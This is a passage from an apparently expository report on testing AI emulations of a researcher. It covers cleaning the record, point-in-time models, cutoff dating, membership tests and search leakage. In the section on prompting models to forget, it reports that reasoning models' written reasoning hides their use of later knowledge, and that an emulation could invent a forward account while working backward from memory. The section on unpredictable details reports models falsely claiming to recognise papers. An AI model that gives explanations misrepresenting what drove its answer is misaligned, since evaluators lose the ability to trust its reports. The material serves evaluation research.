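For a senior alignment researcher who is usually the last author, this suggests that the framing and interpretation in a joint paper are better evidence of her thinking than the choice of research method, though this is only a tendency. When the method of identifying writers was checked against what authors reported in nearly 1,300 papers, 88 percent of the people it identified had said they were writers, but it missed 31 percent of those who had said so. Coauthors also borrow each other's macros, and someone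 who supplied the central idea in conversation may leave no macros at all.

The tester can ask the researcher and her coauthors who was responsible for the question, the method and the interpretation in each joint paper. Single-author posts, reviews and comments have no credit to divide, so they should carry the most weight. Joint papers still belong in the record, labelled as joint, because she knew what was in them. The rule for the holdout should be stricter, because the conclusions of a 2025 paper on which she was the twelfth of thirty authors are a poor standard for judging a model of her.

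### Work written with AI help

Language models now contribute to much scientific prose. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), a detector flagged 2.7 percent of non-review computer science papers in 2023 and 23.3 percent in 2025. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) lists an estimate for full papers from four publishers that rises from 12 percent in 2023 to 57 percent in 2025. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates the share of assisted papers at 20 percent in 2024, 54 percent in 2025 and 87 percent in the first half of 2026. The 2025 figure could be as high as 80 percent under other assumptions about how astronomers' vocabulary would have changed without language models.

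The fields and methods differ too much for a direct comparison, and the estimates concern prose, not the source of the ideas. But the direction is clear, and it creates a problem for a test with a cutoff at the end of 2023, because the record is mostly in the researcher's own words and some of the target papers may not be. If a chatbot helped write a target paper, an emulation could lose marks for reproducing the researcher's earlier style or gain marks for slipping into a chatbot's style. This is a reason to compare claims and arguments instead of wording.

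AI editing can change the claims as well. *New LessWrong Editor Also an Update to Our LLM Policy* warns that it often adds qualifiers and swaps vocabulary in ways that alter the meaning, and that authors may not notice. The forum now requires authors to put a model's output in marked blocks, which a tester can remove from the record. Text outside the blocks may still contain a model's ideas, since the policy lets authors develop arguments with a model's help and write them up themselves. One commenter dictates posts, has a model turn the recording into a draft, and edits the result. Here the recording would be better evidence of the person's thinking than the post.

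Some writers have a rule about which text they write themselves, which makes the sorting easier. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison lets a model update his code's documentation but says he writes any text that expresses opinions or uses "I" himself (Willison, 2026). A tester can ask the researcher for her rule and the date she adopted it, label the doubtful items, and run the test with and without them.

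### How much material one person offers

Most researchers have a thin record. In *PreScience*, the median author had published eight earlier papers. The mean was 25.5 because a few authors had published many more. The benchmark counts only papers on arXiv, so some authors have written more than it shows. It stores only titles and abstracts, and at about 187 words per abstract, eight papers come to roughly 1,500 words. Their full texts might run to 60,000 words, much of it technical detail written by coauthors.

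By comparison, Carlsmith's report alone has about 260,000 characters, or more than 40,000 words, all by one author who explains why he holds his views and how confident he is. A tester may have hundreds of essays, talks and comments by a writer this prolific. But length overstates the amount of evidence, because writers repeat themselves. The report is also available as a video presentation, slides and an audio version, which add little about how Carlsmith would approach a new question.

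A thin record also limits the scoring. A researcher with eight papers in her career may have published only two or three of them during the holdout period, which is too few for a precise score. Testing a model of her is probably not worthwhile unless she also wrote many comments and reviews.

### Giving the record to the model

Placing the record in the prompt is the safest choice when it fits, because the tester can read or search everything the model receives, and can delete a misdated item and run the test again. Eight abstracts fit easily, and so does Carlsmith's report, at roughly 65,000 tokens. A larger archive has to be shortened, which can leak later information into the record. In one of the methods that Li and colleagues compare, a language model condenses up to 60 recent papers into a paragraph. If that model's training data covers how the field developed afterward, its summary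 may stress the ideas that later succeeded.

Retrieval can handle a large archive, provided it searches a fixed collection that the tester has already checked. A date filter on a live search engine is not enough. El Lahib and colleagues tried one on about 390 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. At least one page contained major information from after the cutoff for 71 percent of the questions on Google and 81 percent on DuckDuckGo. They then tested a model on 93 questions for which a page revealed the answer. They measured the error in its probability forecasts with the Brier score, which is 0.25 for a forecaster who always answers 50 percent. The model scored 0.24 with pages free of later information and 0.11 with pages that leaked it seriously, so nearly all of its apparent skill came from the leaks.

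Fine-tuning needs the most text. Even the decade of private writing behind #IAN, close to 200 times the length of Carlsmith's report, was not enough to train a model that answered questions well. Dating mistakes are also harder to correct, because the tester cannot delete one document from a model's weights and usually has to retrain from the start.

Some developers fine-tune a model on pairs, each made up of a researcher's work up to some date and the paper that followed. Both parts of every pair must predate the cutoff. If the test covers 2024 and 2025, the developer could train on the researcher's work up to 2021 paired with her papers from 2022, but not on her work up to 2023 paired with a paper from 2024.

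## Obtaining a model that has not seen the later work

Cleaning the record is not enough if the underlying language model was trained on the later papers. A tester whose cutoff is the end of 2023 can train a model only on text from before 2024, or find an existing model whose training stopped at about that time. The tester can also seal predictions about work that does not exist yet and wait for it to appear. The easiest but least reliable option is to try to suppress or remove what a current model has learned about the later work.

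| Option | Cleanliness | Capability | Cost | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a point-in-time model | High, if the dates and the later tuning are sound | Low at any affordable size | Thousands of dollars for a small model, hundreds of millions for a leading one | The time needed to build it |
| Use an existing model and score only work from after its cutoff | Fairly high, if the stated cutoff is right | Moderate for older models, high for new ones | Low | None, but new models leave little work to score |
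| Seal forecasts from the best current model | Complete | The highest available | Low | Months to years |
| Tell a current model to ignore later events | Poor | The highest available | Low | None |

### Training on text up to a date

Finance researchers have built many of the recent point-in-time models, because lookahead bias can ruin a backtest. For *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. The team selected web pages by the date on which a crawler, a program that copies web pages, had saved them. A page saved in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it can't mention anything from 2016. The saved copy also keeps the wording of that day, which excludes later silent revisions.

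A pretrained model only continues text, so developers train it further on example questions and answers. The usual examples could contain later facts, because people or recent models wrote the answers. Yan and colleagues instead made new examples from each year's web pages. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, turned the pages into questions and answers, and a script rejected any pair with a word not on the source page, apart from connecting words such as pronouns and conjunctions. About 60,000 pairs per year remained. The rule keeps out later facts, but the 2026 model still determined what the questions were.

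He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, used the same set of examples to tune all their ChronoGPT-Instruct models, whose cutoffs range from 1999 to 2024. They screened public collections of examples with GPT-4.1 and kept only the roughly 425,000 that it rated, with full confidence, as using no knowledge from after 1999. They concede that this filter is imperfect, and GPT-3 had written some of the examples. Still, when they asked the models to complete sentences about presidents and major events, no model correctly completed a sentence about one from after its cutoff.

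The models also made mistakes about events from before their training cutoffs. Given a list of the preceding presidents, every version from 2015 to 2024 gave George W. Bush instead of Barack Obama as the winner of the 2008 election. A model this weak is unlikely to reproduce a researcher's argument about probes.

In the working paper *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained language models on web text in chronological order and saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, as the training passed each date. Their larger model has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. According to the abstract, the checkpoints are monthly, but according to the full paper they are yearly and the team releases those from the end of each year. The December 2023 checkpoint would suit the tester in the example.

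Kelly and colleagues' results show a larger loss in performance from removing lookahead bias than the "very little" they report. Over seven tests, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 58.1 percent, while Gemma-3-4B, a model of similar size that Google trained without a date restriction, averaged 69.2. The restricted model nearly matched Gemma-3-4B on questions about everyday physical common sense, with 79 percent against 80, but scored 35 percent against 55 on a harder set of school science questions. A smaller Gemma with 1 billion parameters averaged 58.5 over the seven tests, so the restricted model performed about as well as an unrestricted one a quarter of its size.

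Most of this weakness probably comes from small budgets, not from the date restriction. DatedGPT averaged up to 41.8 percent on its tests, slightly above unrestricted models of similar size. Its 2024 version scored about 24 percent on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions on which guessing would give 25 percent, but the unrestricted small models scored only 23 to 28 percent. An automatic judge preferred ChronoGPT-Instruct to an unrestricted rival, Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, in only 13 to 17 percent of comparisons, but ChronoGPT-Instruct was trained on about one thirty-first as much text. If someone funds larger clean models, they should therefore be much better.

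The models' input limits are also a problem for emulation. DatedGPT and the models of Kelly and colleagues can process only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words. A typical author's eight abstracts would leave no room for a question, and Carlsmith's report is more than thirty times the limit. The tester would have to fine-tune the model on the researcher's record or retrieve a few passages for each question, and both methods have drawbacks.

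### talkie, a model from 1930

Some groups have trained models with much earlier cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces Polish models of this kind, lists Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained only on English text from before 1913. No one could use these vintage models to emulate a living researcher, but they are useful here because leaks are easy to recognise. A model with a 1930 cutoff should have no information about the United Nations, whereas in a model with a late-2023 cutoff, a leaked idea from early 2024 may look like a good prediction.

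Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe such a model in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to that date are in the public domain in the United States.

Later text can get into such a collection when a library records the wrong date for a modern document, or when a new edition of an old book adds an introduction or footnotes. To catch these, Levine and colleagues built a classifier that uses n-grams, short runs of consecutive words, to remove documents containing phrases that are too modern, but it missed some. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who was first elected in 1932, and listed laws from 1933 and 1935.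 An earlier version with 7 billion parameters had also learned about Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal legislation. The 13-billion version has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Cleaning the text involves a similar compromise. All of it comes from paper, so software has to recognise the letters in scanned pages. Conventional software makes so many errors that a model trained on its output learns only 30 percent as efficiently, for the same amount of computing, as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic corrections raise this to about 70 percent. Newer software based on language models is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text, so the talkie team is building its own recognition system for historical documents.

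To make talkie answer questions, the team first trained it on old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and guides to letter writing. It still did not follow instructions well enough, so the team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers and trained it toward the ones Claude preferred. Claude's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A last round of training used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this gave talkie some modern habits, and the smaller version ended up talking in "listicles". This influence would matter for an emulation even if it introduced no later facts, because a judge from 2026 might favour arguments that became popular after the cutoff.

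The team also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computing, but on text from the modern web. On average, talkie does worse than its twin on standard tests. About half the gap disappears when the tests leave out questions that would make no sense in 1930, and the two models perform similarly on basic language and number tasks. The team suspects that scanning errors and the choice of subjects in old texts explain much of the rest. A similar twin would help in testing an emulation, because it would show how much performance the tester loses by restricting the training text.

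The team measured talkie's surprise, in bits per byte, at nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Surprise is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. It rises after 1930, most noticeably for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), the paper on TypewriterLM, reports a similar increase for talkie, from 1.14 bits per byte for text before the cutoff to 1.61 after it. These averages show that most later text is unfamiliar to the model, but they didn't reveal the Roosevelt leak, so separate checks are needed to find particular leaks.

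In April 2026, Levine and colleagues hoped to release a GPT-3-level model that summer, and estimated that they could eventually collect enough old text for one at the level of the original ChatGPT. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) still described the 13-billion-parameter version of talkie as one of the largest models of its kind, and no larger version seems to have appeared by early October. The paper reports an experiment in which 240 people used talkie for short, structured tasks, chosen partly because the model loses coherence in long conversations. Its context window is also only 2,048 tokens, according to *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, the Hugging Face page for a copy of the model.

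### Reducing the cost

A hobbyist can train a tiny vintage model cheaply. In *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, Constantin (2026) spent about $80 on one with 340 million parameters and a cutoff of 1900. Each DatedGPT model took about 2,000 GPU-hours (hours of use of one training processor), and the 4-billion-parameter model of Kelly and colleagues took about 28,000. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, those models cost about $4,000 and $56,000. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans mentioned a cost of more than $200 million for a leading model.

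Evans suggested sharing most of that cost between models with different cutoffs. A developer would train one model on text in date order up to 2021 and then copy it. One copy would train on the text up to 2021 again, while the other would continue on text from 2022 to 2024. This would produce both a clean model and a current one. Evans warned that both might be slightly worse than models trained in the normal way, because the kind of text changes during training.

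Kelly and colleagues do something close to this by saving checkpoints during a single run, but they don't give the older checkpoints extra training. Yan and colleagues trained the twelve DatedGPT models separately, which took about 24,000 GPU-hours in total. Kelly and colleagues used slightly more hours, on newer and faster processors, to produce a series of models three times as large.

A developer with an early cutoff may also have too little text to train on. Evans's solution is to train a weak model on the available clean text, have it rewrite those documents in many different ways, and train a better model on both the originals and the rewrites. The synthetic text contains no later facts if the weak model contains none. Otherwise, the new model will be trained on the same later facts many times in different words. A developer could start from talkie, for example, but would first have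 to deal with what it has learned about Roosevelt.

For a cutoff at the end of 2023, the amount of text is a smaller problem. Evans pointed out that most of today's high-quality text already existed by 2021, including the scientific papers and encyclopedias that matter most for forecasting science. A tester still needs money, or a laboratory willing to save a checkpoint at the right moment during a large training run.

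### Using a model that already exists

A language model has not seen anything published after its training ended, so a tester can choose an existing model and score only the researcher's work from after that date. However, *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of forecasting, notes that the most capable models have the most recent cutoffs and so leave the fewest events to predict. To compare several models on the same events, the tester must use events from after the latest of their cutoffs.

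Suppose a model's training ended ten months ago, and the researcher publishes two papers and fifty reviews, replies and comments a year. The tester can expect one or two papers and about forty of the smaller items since then. If one of the papers was under way before the cutoff, there may be no new project to predict, but the smaller items are still enough for a rough conditional test of her judgement.

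Older models allow a longer holdout period. *A Language Model from 1913* lists Meta's Llama 3.1 with a 2023 cutoff. Meta released it in 2024 in versions of up to 405 billion parameters, about a hundred times the size of the largest model by Kelly and colleagues. Its context window can hold Carlsmith's whole report, and its weights are public, so Meta can't change or withdraw the tester's copy during a test. Llama 3.1 is well behind current models, but for the deception-detection researcher it would allow a test on nearly three years of work without any new pretraining. The tester would still have to verify the cutoff, because post-training examples may be more recent than the pretraining text.

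Fine-tuning does not make a model's training cutoff earlier. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a vintage model of classical Chinese, excludes MonadGPT from its list of models with real cutoffs because MonadGPT is a modern model fine-tuned on historical text. An emulation fine-tuned from a current model also keeps that model's cutoff.

### Telling a model to forget

The easiest approach is to tell an existing model to act as if it had not seen the later work. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tests prompts that set a cutoff date for the model's memory and forbid it to use anything later. If some later fact feels familiar, the instruction is to "assume you never learned it". *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) tries to improve on such prompts by making the model recall things first.

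Li and colleagues measured how well telling a model to ignore later knowledge works in forecasting. They gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. About 200 of the questions were decided before any of the models' cutoffs, so the models had probably read the answers. The rest were decided after all the cutoffs. The models were much more accurate on the older questions. The team then told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If this had worked, the models would have done equally well on both sets, but 52 percent of the gap in accuracy remained.

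Question difficulty is unlikely to explain the worse scores on newer questions. The team compared two models on questions from the last three months of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204, where lower is better. On questions later than both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, with 0.21 against DeepSeek's 0.23.

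The instruction closed 91 percent of the gap for questions about business but only 33 percent for politics and international affairs, perhaps because the models had read a lot about events such as elections. If the same applies to research, knowledge of a well-known researcher's most discussed paper would be the hardest to suppress. That is also the paper a tester would most want the emulation to predict.

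Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably show whether it used knowledge of later work. When all the models wrote out their reasoning, the gap in Brier score was 0.097 for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering, and 0.067 for the others. Yet almost 99 percent of the reasoning models' reasoning contained no reference to anything after the date. An emulation could similarly give a convincing account of how the 2023 record leads to the 2025 paper when it actually remembers the paper and has worked backward.

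Yakura and colleagues note that instructions are especially unreliable when the later information bears on a question only indirectly. For example, if a model's training data includes an experiment in which probes failed on long tasks, its answers may all be more doubtful about probes without mentioning the experiment. Some finance researchers hide company names so that a model can't identify the firm. Hiding the researcher's name would not help much here, since a detailed record of someone's ideas identifies that person without a name.

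Unlearning, unlike an instruction, changes the model's weights through extra training so that it loses selected knowledge. The tester would have to specify everything to remove. The researcher's 2024 papers are easy to list, but other people summarised, criticised and built on them, and the field may have changed direction because of them. Removing only the papers would leave much of this in the model, and removing everything from 2024 and 2025 would come close to training a new model.

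Evans proposed a variant in which a developer labels every training document with its date, so that a user can later ask the model to answer as of 2023. He called this a complement to a true vintage model, because information from later documents may still leak into the answers.

### Sealing forecasts about future work

No cleaning is necessary if the work does not exist yet. The tester can use the best model available, with search tools and the researcher's complete record up to the present. The procedure is simple:

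1. Fix the record, the model, the number of attempts and the scoring rules.
2. Produce forecasts from the emulation and from every baseline on the same day.
3. Compute a hash of the file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and publish only the hash.
4. At the end of the holdout period, publish the file and score it.

Publishing the hash proves when the forecasts existed without revealing them. The researcher should not see them, because she might take up a good idea from the list or avoid a project to prove the emulation wrong. The baselines have to be in the same file, because someone making a baseline forecast from the field's literature in 2028 could no longer do so with only 2026 knowledge.

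The tester may have to wait two years to check open predictions, and longer if the researcher works on slow projects. Conditional predictions can be checked much sooner. When the researcher agrees to review a paper, the tester can give the emulation the same paper that day, seal its review, and compare the two reviews as soon as she finishes hers. If she writes fifty reviews, replies and comments a year, this would yield about a dozen comparisons in three months.

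By the time the longer forecasts can be scored, the model that made them will be out of date. The results for a 2026 emulation will still be evidence about the method of building emulations, but people in 2028 will want to know about a newer emulation, which will need its own test.

### Clean and weak, or capable and contaminated

The models least likely to have been trained on the later work are far weaker than any model people would use as an emulation. A 4-billion-parameter model may fail to predict the researcher's interpretation because it is too weak to process the question correctly. If a leading model predicts the interpretation, that may be because its training data included the answer.

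He and colleagues treat their clean model's result as a conservative lower bound. They used several models to sort news headlines into good and bad news for a company's shares, then calculated the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of trading on the answers. The clean model achieved 0.95 and a larger unrestricted one 1.76, so they conclude that at least 54 percent of the apparent skill did not depend on leakage. For emulations, the same reasoning may give a range too wide to be useful. If a clean model matches the researcher on 10 percent of questions and a current one on 45 percent, the current model's real skill could be almost anywhere between the two. It could even be below 10 percent because, if Gwern is right about newer chatbots, a stronger model may imitate the researcher less well than a weaker one.

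Tests on small models may also understate how much leakage matters. Yan and colleagues compared forecasts from models that had not seen the year in question with forecasts from the 2024 version of the same family. The 2024 version did significantly better for DatedGPT and for the models of Kelly and colleagues, but not for ChronoGPT, which was poor at the task anyway. A model that retains little later knowledge will show little leakage, so finding no effect in such a model would not show that a leading model is safe to use on the same questions.

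For a researcher with a suitable record, the best compromise at present is probably to use two models. The tester runs the full test on a large older model with public weights and a 2023 cutoff, and on the same day seals forecasts from the current model that people want to use. The tester can score the older model immediately on work from 2024 and 2025. Sealing forecasts from the older model too would show how much a better model improves the emulation when neither model has seen the later work.

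## Checking whether later information leaked in

A test on an older model depends on an accurate cutoff date, and developers' statements about that date can be ambiguous. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) note in *FinCutBench* that Anthropic gives two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5: February 2025 for the end of its general and reliable knowledge, and July 2025 for the end of its full training data. A tester who used the February date would treat five months of papers as unseen, though the model may have been trained on them.

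The release date sets a firmer limit. *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that a model with public weights can't contain anything from after its release, though the release date is less reliable for models available only through the developer's service. Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, so its weights can't contain the deception-detection researcher's 2025 papers, whatever its true cutoff, and only her work from before the release needs further checks.

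### Stated and effective cutoffs

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, define a model's effective cutoff for a resource, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches best. They collected about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, with one version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then estimated the effective cutoff in three steps:

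1. Measure the model's surprise at the first 512 tokens of every version.
2. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of the values and average the rest.
3. Take the month with the lowest average surprise as the effective cutoff.

The method correctly gave a cutoff of March 2020 for three models trained on the Pile, a public collection that includes a copy of Wikipedia from that month. Another model, RedPajama, had a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 in its training data, but its effective cutoff was in mid-2019.

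Cheng and colleagues searched the training data to find out why. A crawl of the web from 2023 contains many pages that copied Wikipedia years earlier, and over 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Deduplication software, which removes repeated text, had missed copies that differed only in details such as spacing or citation numbers, so the old versions outnumbered the new one.

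A holdout test depends on the latest information the model has seen, which may be later than its effective cutoff. The effective cutoff shows only which version dominates the model's knowledge. RedPajama's training data included the 2023 copy, so a tester who took 2019 as the model's cutoff would run a contaminated test.

Cheng and colleagues also tried the method on *New York Times* articles, which, like research papers, accumulate over time instead of replacing one another. Surprise rose in early 2020, when the models' web data ended. A tester could look for a similar rise in papers and posts from the whole alignment field. One researcher's output would be far too small, because the Wikipedia estimates became unstable at about 50 documents per month.

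If the training data is public, the tester can search it. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes how Cheng and colleagues did this with OLMo, a model whose training data Ai2 publishes. They also analysed some closed models but could not verify those results. The latest web crawl in the first OLMo's data dates from June 2023, so the model would suit a test with a cutoff at the end of that year. However, it has only 7 billion parameters and would probably emulate the researcher poorly.

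### Questions about dated events

A tester can also ask a model about events from before and after its supposed cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* does this with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. The team first measured several models' surprise at a description of each event and its year. As with talkie, the other historical models' surprise rose around their cutoffs, but that of a modern version of Llama 3.1 stayed nearly flat.

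Since such averages can hide individual leaks, the team also asked the models to explain each event and say when it happened. They used the 1,744 events that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a modern model, could answer correctly, and had it grade the other models' answers. The model talkie, which has a 1930 cutoff, gave the right year and correct further details for 34.5 percent of the earlier events and none of the 1,025 later ones. When the year was not required, the figures were 53.3 and 0.9 percent.

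A model's failure to answer questions about events after its cutoff is informative only if it can answer questions about earlier events. TimeCapsuleLLM, with a cutoff of 1875, got no answers fully right for either period, so its failure on later events is little evidence that nothing leaked in. Before instruction tuning, talkie scored only 2.9 percent on earlier events, which suggests that a model may have knowledge it can't yet express. Even talkie's strict score of zero on later events doesn't rule out leakage, since it can name Roosevelt as president in 1936.

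The team traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to a dating error. Libraries often date a journal by the year it began, so later volumes of journals founded before 1913 passed the filter. One such volume contained information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A tester could make the same mistake by dating a researcher's running notes or series of posts by the first entry.

FinCutBench uses more questions to date the cutoff to the month. Li and colleagues wrote 9,000 four-choice questions about financial facts, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Each model answers every question three times without search. The researchers test whether accuracy falls over time, then fit a curve that starts at a high level, declines in a straight line and ends at a low level. They take the first month at the low level as the model's cutoff. They repeat the procedure on 1,000 resamples to see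 how much the date depends on the choice of questions.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary | Middle 90 percent of resamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

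The results suggest that the two GPT models contain some information from after the stated cutoff. A tester should therefore leave a gap of several months between the stated cutoff and the first target paper.

The boundary also depends on the subject. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it was March 2026 for questions about market movements and August 2026 for questions about economic policy. A tester would therefore need questions about alignment research, such as which paper reported a certain result. The method can also fail on weak models. Accuracy never fell significantly for Qwen3.5-4B, so the method could not date its cutoff. A model may still know individual facts from after its boundary, including the contents of a target paper.

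### Testing for a particular paper

A membership test tries to tell whether a particular document was in a model's training data. Most such tests measure how well the model predicts the document's text, because a model usually predicts text from its training data better than new text. The method in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) needs only the model's output. It has the model continue a passage and counts the short runs of words that match the original.

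Many membership tests appeared to work because researchers evaluated them on seen documents from before a model's cutoff and unseen documents from after it, so a test could score well by detecting a document's date. *SoK* (2024), a review of membership tests, demonstrates this with a classifier that looks only at a document's vocabulary, without using the language model. On WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, the classifier had an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.5 for guessing, meaning it would rank a random seen document above a random unseen one 99 percent of the time. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) raises the same objection, and *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports much higher scores when the unseen documents are later than the seen ones.

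*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) tested the objection by comparing two sets of Wikipedia articles that the model had not trained on. One was an older set the developers had held back, and the other dated from after 2023. A leading membership test still distinguished between them.

A useful test for leakage compares how well the model predicts the target paper with how well it predicts text of the same kind and date that can't have been in its training data, such as the researcher's unpublished drafts from the same months. The dates should match because otherwise the test may only detect when each text was written, which the tester already knows. If the model predicts the published paper much better than the drafts, the paper may have been in its training data. But published papers are also more polished, which may make them easier to predict. With two or three target papers, the tester could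 hardly separate the two explanations.

Even a perfect membership test would miss a result that the model had learned from other people's discussions of the paper.

### Details that no one could have predicted

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, checked whether a model's forecasts contained information that nobody could have had at the time. They gave a language model transcripts of companies' earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked about risks in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist when the calls took place, appeared in 6.8 percent of the answers. They also gave the model only the biographies of candidates in very close US House elections and asked it to pick the winners. It was right 70 to 80 percent of the time, though researchers generally treat such elections as unpredictable.

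If a model correctly predicts something unpredictable, that is strong evidence of leakage, but a model that makes no such predictions may still be using later information in less obvious ways.

Research papers contain many details that can't be predicted from earlier work. In the example, someone who understood probes might expect accuracy to fall on long tasks, but could not know that it would fall from 95 to exactly 60 percent. If the emulation repeatedly gives both figures, the result has probably leaked in. The tester can also ask for the name of a new dataset or a first-time coauthor. Models sometimes falsely report recognising a paper, so questions about real titles should be mixed with questions about invented ones. If a model reports recognising six of ten real titles and five of ten invented ones, its answers are almost worthless as evidence.

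### Dating each claim in the reasoning

When a model explains its prediction, a tester can check the date of each claim in the explanation. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, break an explanation into single claims and search for the earliest date each was publicly known. They also use Shapley values to estimate how much each claim affected the forecast. A claim's Shapley value is the average change in the forecast score when the claim is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the claims. Twenty claims have over a million possible subsets, so they try only a sample.

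If *φᵢ* is the Shapley value of claim *i*, and *ℓᵢ* is 1 when the claim dates from after the cutoff and 0 otherwise, the leakage rate is

leakage rate = Σ |*φᵢ*| *ℓᵢ* / Σ |*φᵢ*|

Suppose an emulation bases a prediction on the researcher's 2023 criticism of quiz tests (with a value of 0.30), a dataset released in 2024 (0.15), and her general interest in probes (0.05). Only the dataset came out after the cutoff, so the leakage rate is 0.15 of the total value of 0.50, or 30 percent.

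Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 827 questions whose answers became known only after all three models' training cutoffs. Without search, the leakage rate was at most 0.6 percent, mostly because the models occasionally invented claims about later events. With date-filtered search, it rose to between 16.7 and 18.5 percent. The models' training could not have included the answers, so the search results must have caused the increase.

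The team also built a system that dates each claim before the final forecast, searches again to replace any that are too late, and uses only the approved claims in the forecast. On the same questions, it reduced the leakage rate to between 2.7 and 4.2 percent. On a larger set of older questions, it lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

Dating claims can only check those that appear in the model's output, and a later paper memorized in training can affect a prediction without being mentioned. The method is therefore more useful for catching leaks from search than leaks from training.

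### Later text in date-filtered search

El Lahib and colleagues tested search engines' date filters and found that they let in pages that directly revealed the answer for 41 percent of questions on Google and 55 percent on DuckDuckGo. Leaks were more common for older questions, with later information in about 46 percent of the pages from either search engine for questions from 2021, compared with about 27 percent for questions from 2025. Forecasts made with pages free of later information were only about as accurate as forecasts made without search.

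A search engine's ranking can also leak later information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "jan 6" that was restricted to articles from before 2020 but still gave prominent results about US politics. The date gained its political meaning only with the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A live search engine could likewise rank the researcher's 2023 posts higher because they later became important, even if every page is old and unchanged.

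Stricter filtering reduces the problem but does not remove it. For *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasts, a model checked 10,000 search results that had passed a filter and found later facts in 137 of them, or 1.37 percent. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no missed leaks in a sample of 1,000 others. If an emulation reads 50 results and leaks occur independently, the probability of at least one is

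1 − 0.9863⁵⁰ ≈ 0.50

An emulation that searches extensively could thus meet later information in half its predictions.

### Estimating how much leakage raised a score

Finding leakage does not show how much it improved the score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that the common method of comparing a model's performance before and after its cutoff, and attributing the difference to leakage, can give the wrong answer. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions whose answers became known after the models' cutoffs. Four of the models did significantly better on the older half of these questions, although they could not have memorised any of the answers.

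The likely reason is recency. A model legitimately knows more about the world just before its cutoff than about the world a year later, so its forecasts get worse as that knowledge goes out of date. To separate recency from leakage, Zhang and Stadie record two things about each question:

- The signed gap, *g*, is the date on which the answer became known minus the model's cutoff date. If *g* is negative, the answer may have been in the training data.
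- The difficulty, *x*, is a measure that the model's training can't have affected, such as the forecast that a crowd of people made before the answer was known.

Let *m*(*x*, *g*) be the model's average error, *m*₀(*x*, *g*) the error it would have made using only legitimate knowledge, and *L*(*x*, *g*) the reduction due to leakage. Then

*m*(*x*, *g*) = *m*₀(*x*, *g*) − *L*(*x*, *g*), with *L*(*x*, *g*) = 0 when *g* ≥ 0

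Any effect of recency is part of *m*₀, the score without leakage, and *m*₀ can change with *g*. The tester observes only *m*, and Zhang and Stadie prove that the scores alone aren't enough to determine how much leakage lowered it. If the measured Brier score is 0.12 on questions from before the cutoff, leakage could have lowered it by anything from 0 to 0.88, and adding more questions would not narrow that range.

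One solution is to look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memory of the answers ends abruptly. This requires many questions close to a known date. The other solution is to compare the model with a control model that can't have seen any of the answers. If *Δ* is the change in average error from questions before the tested model's cutoff to questions after it, adjusted to the same mix of difficulty, then

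*B* = *Δ*(tested model) − *Δ*(control)

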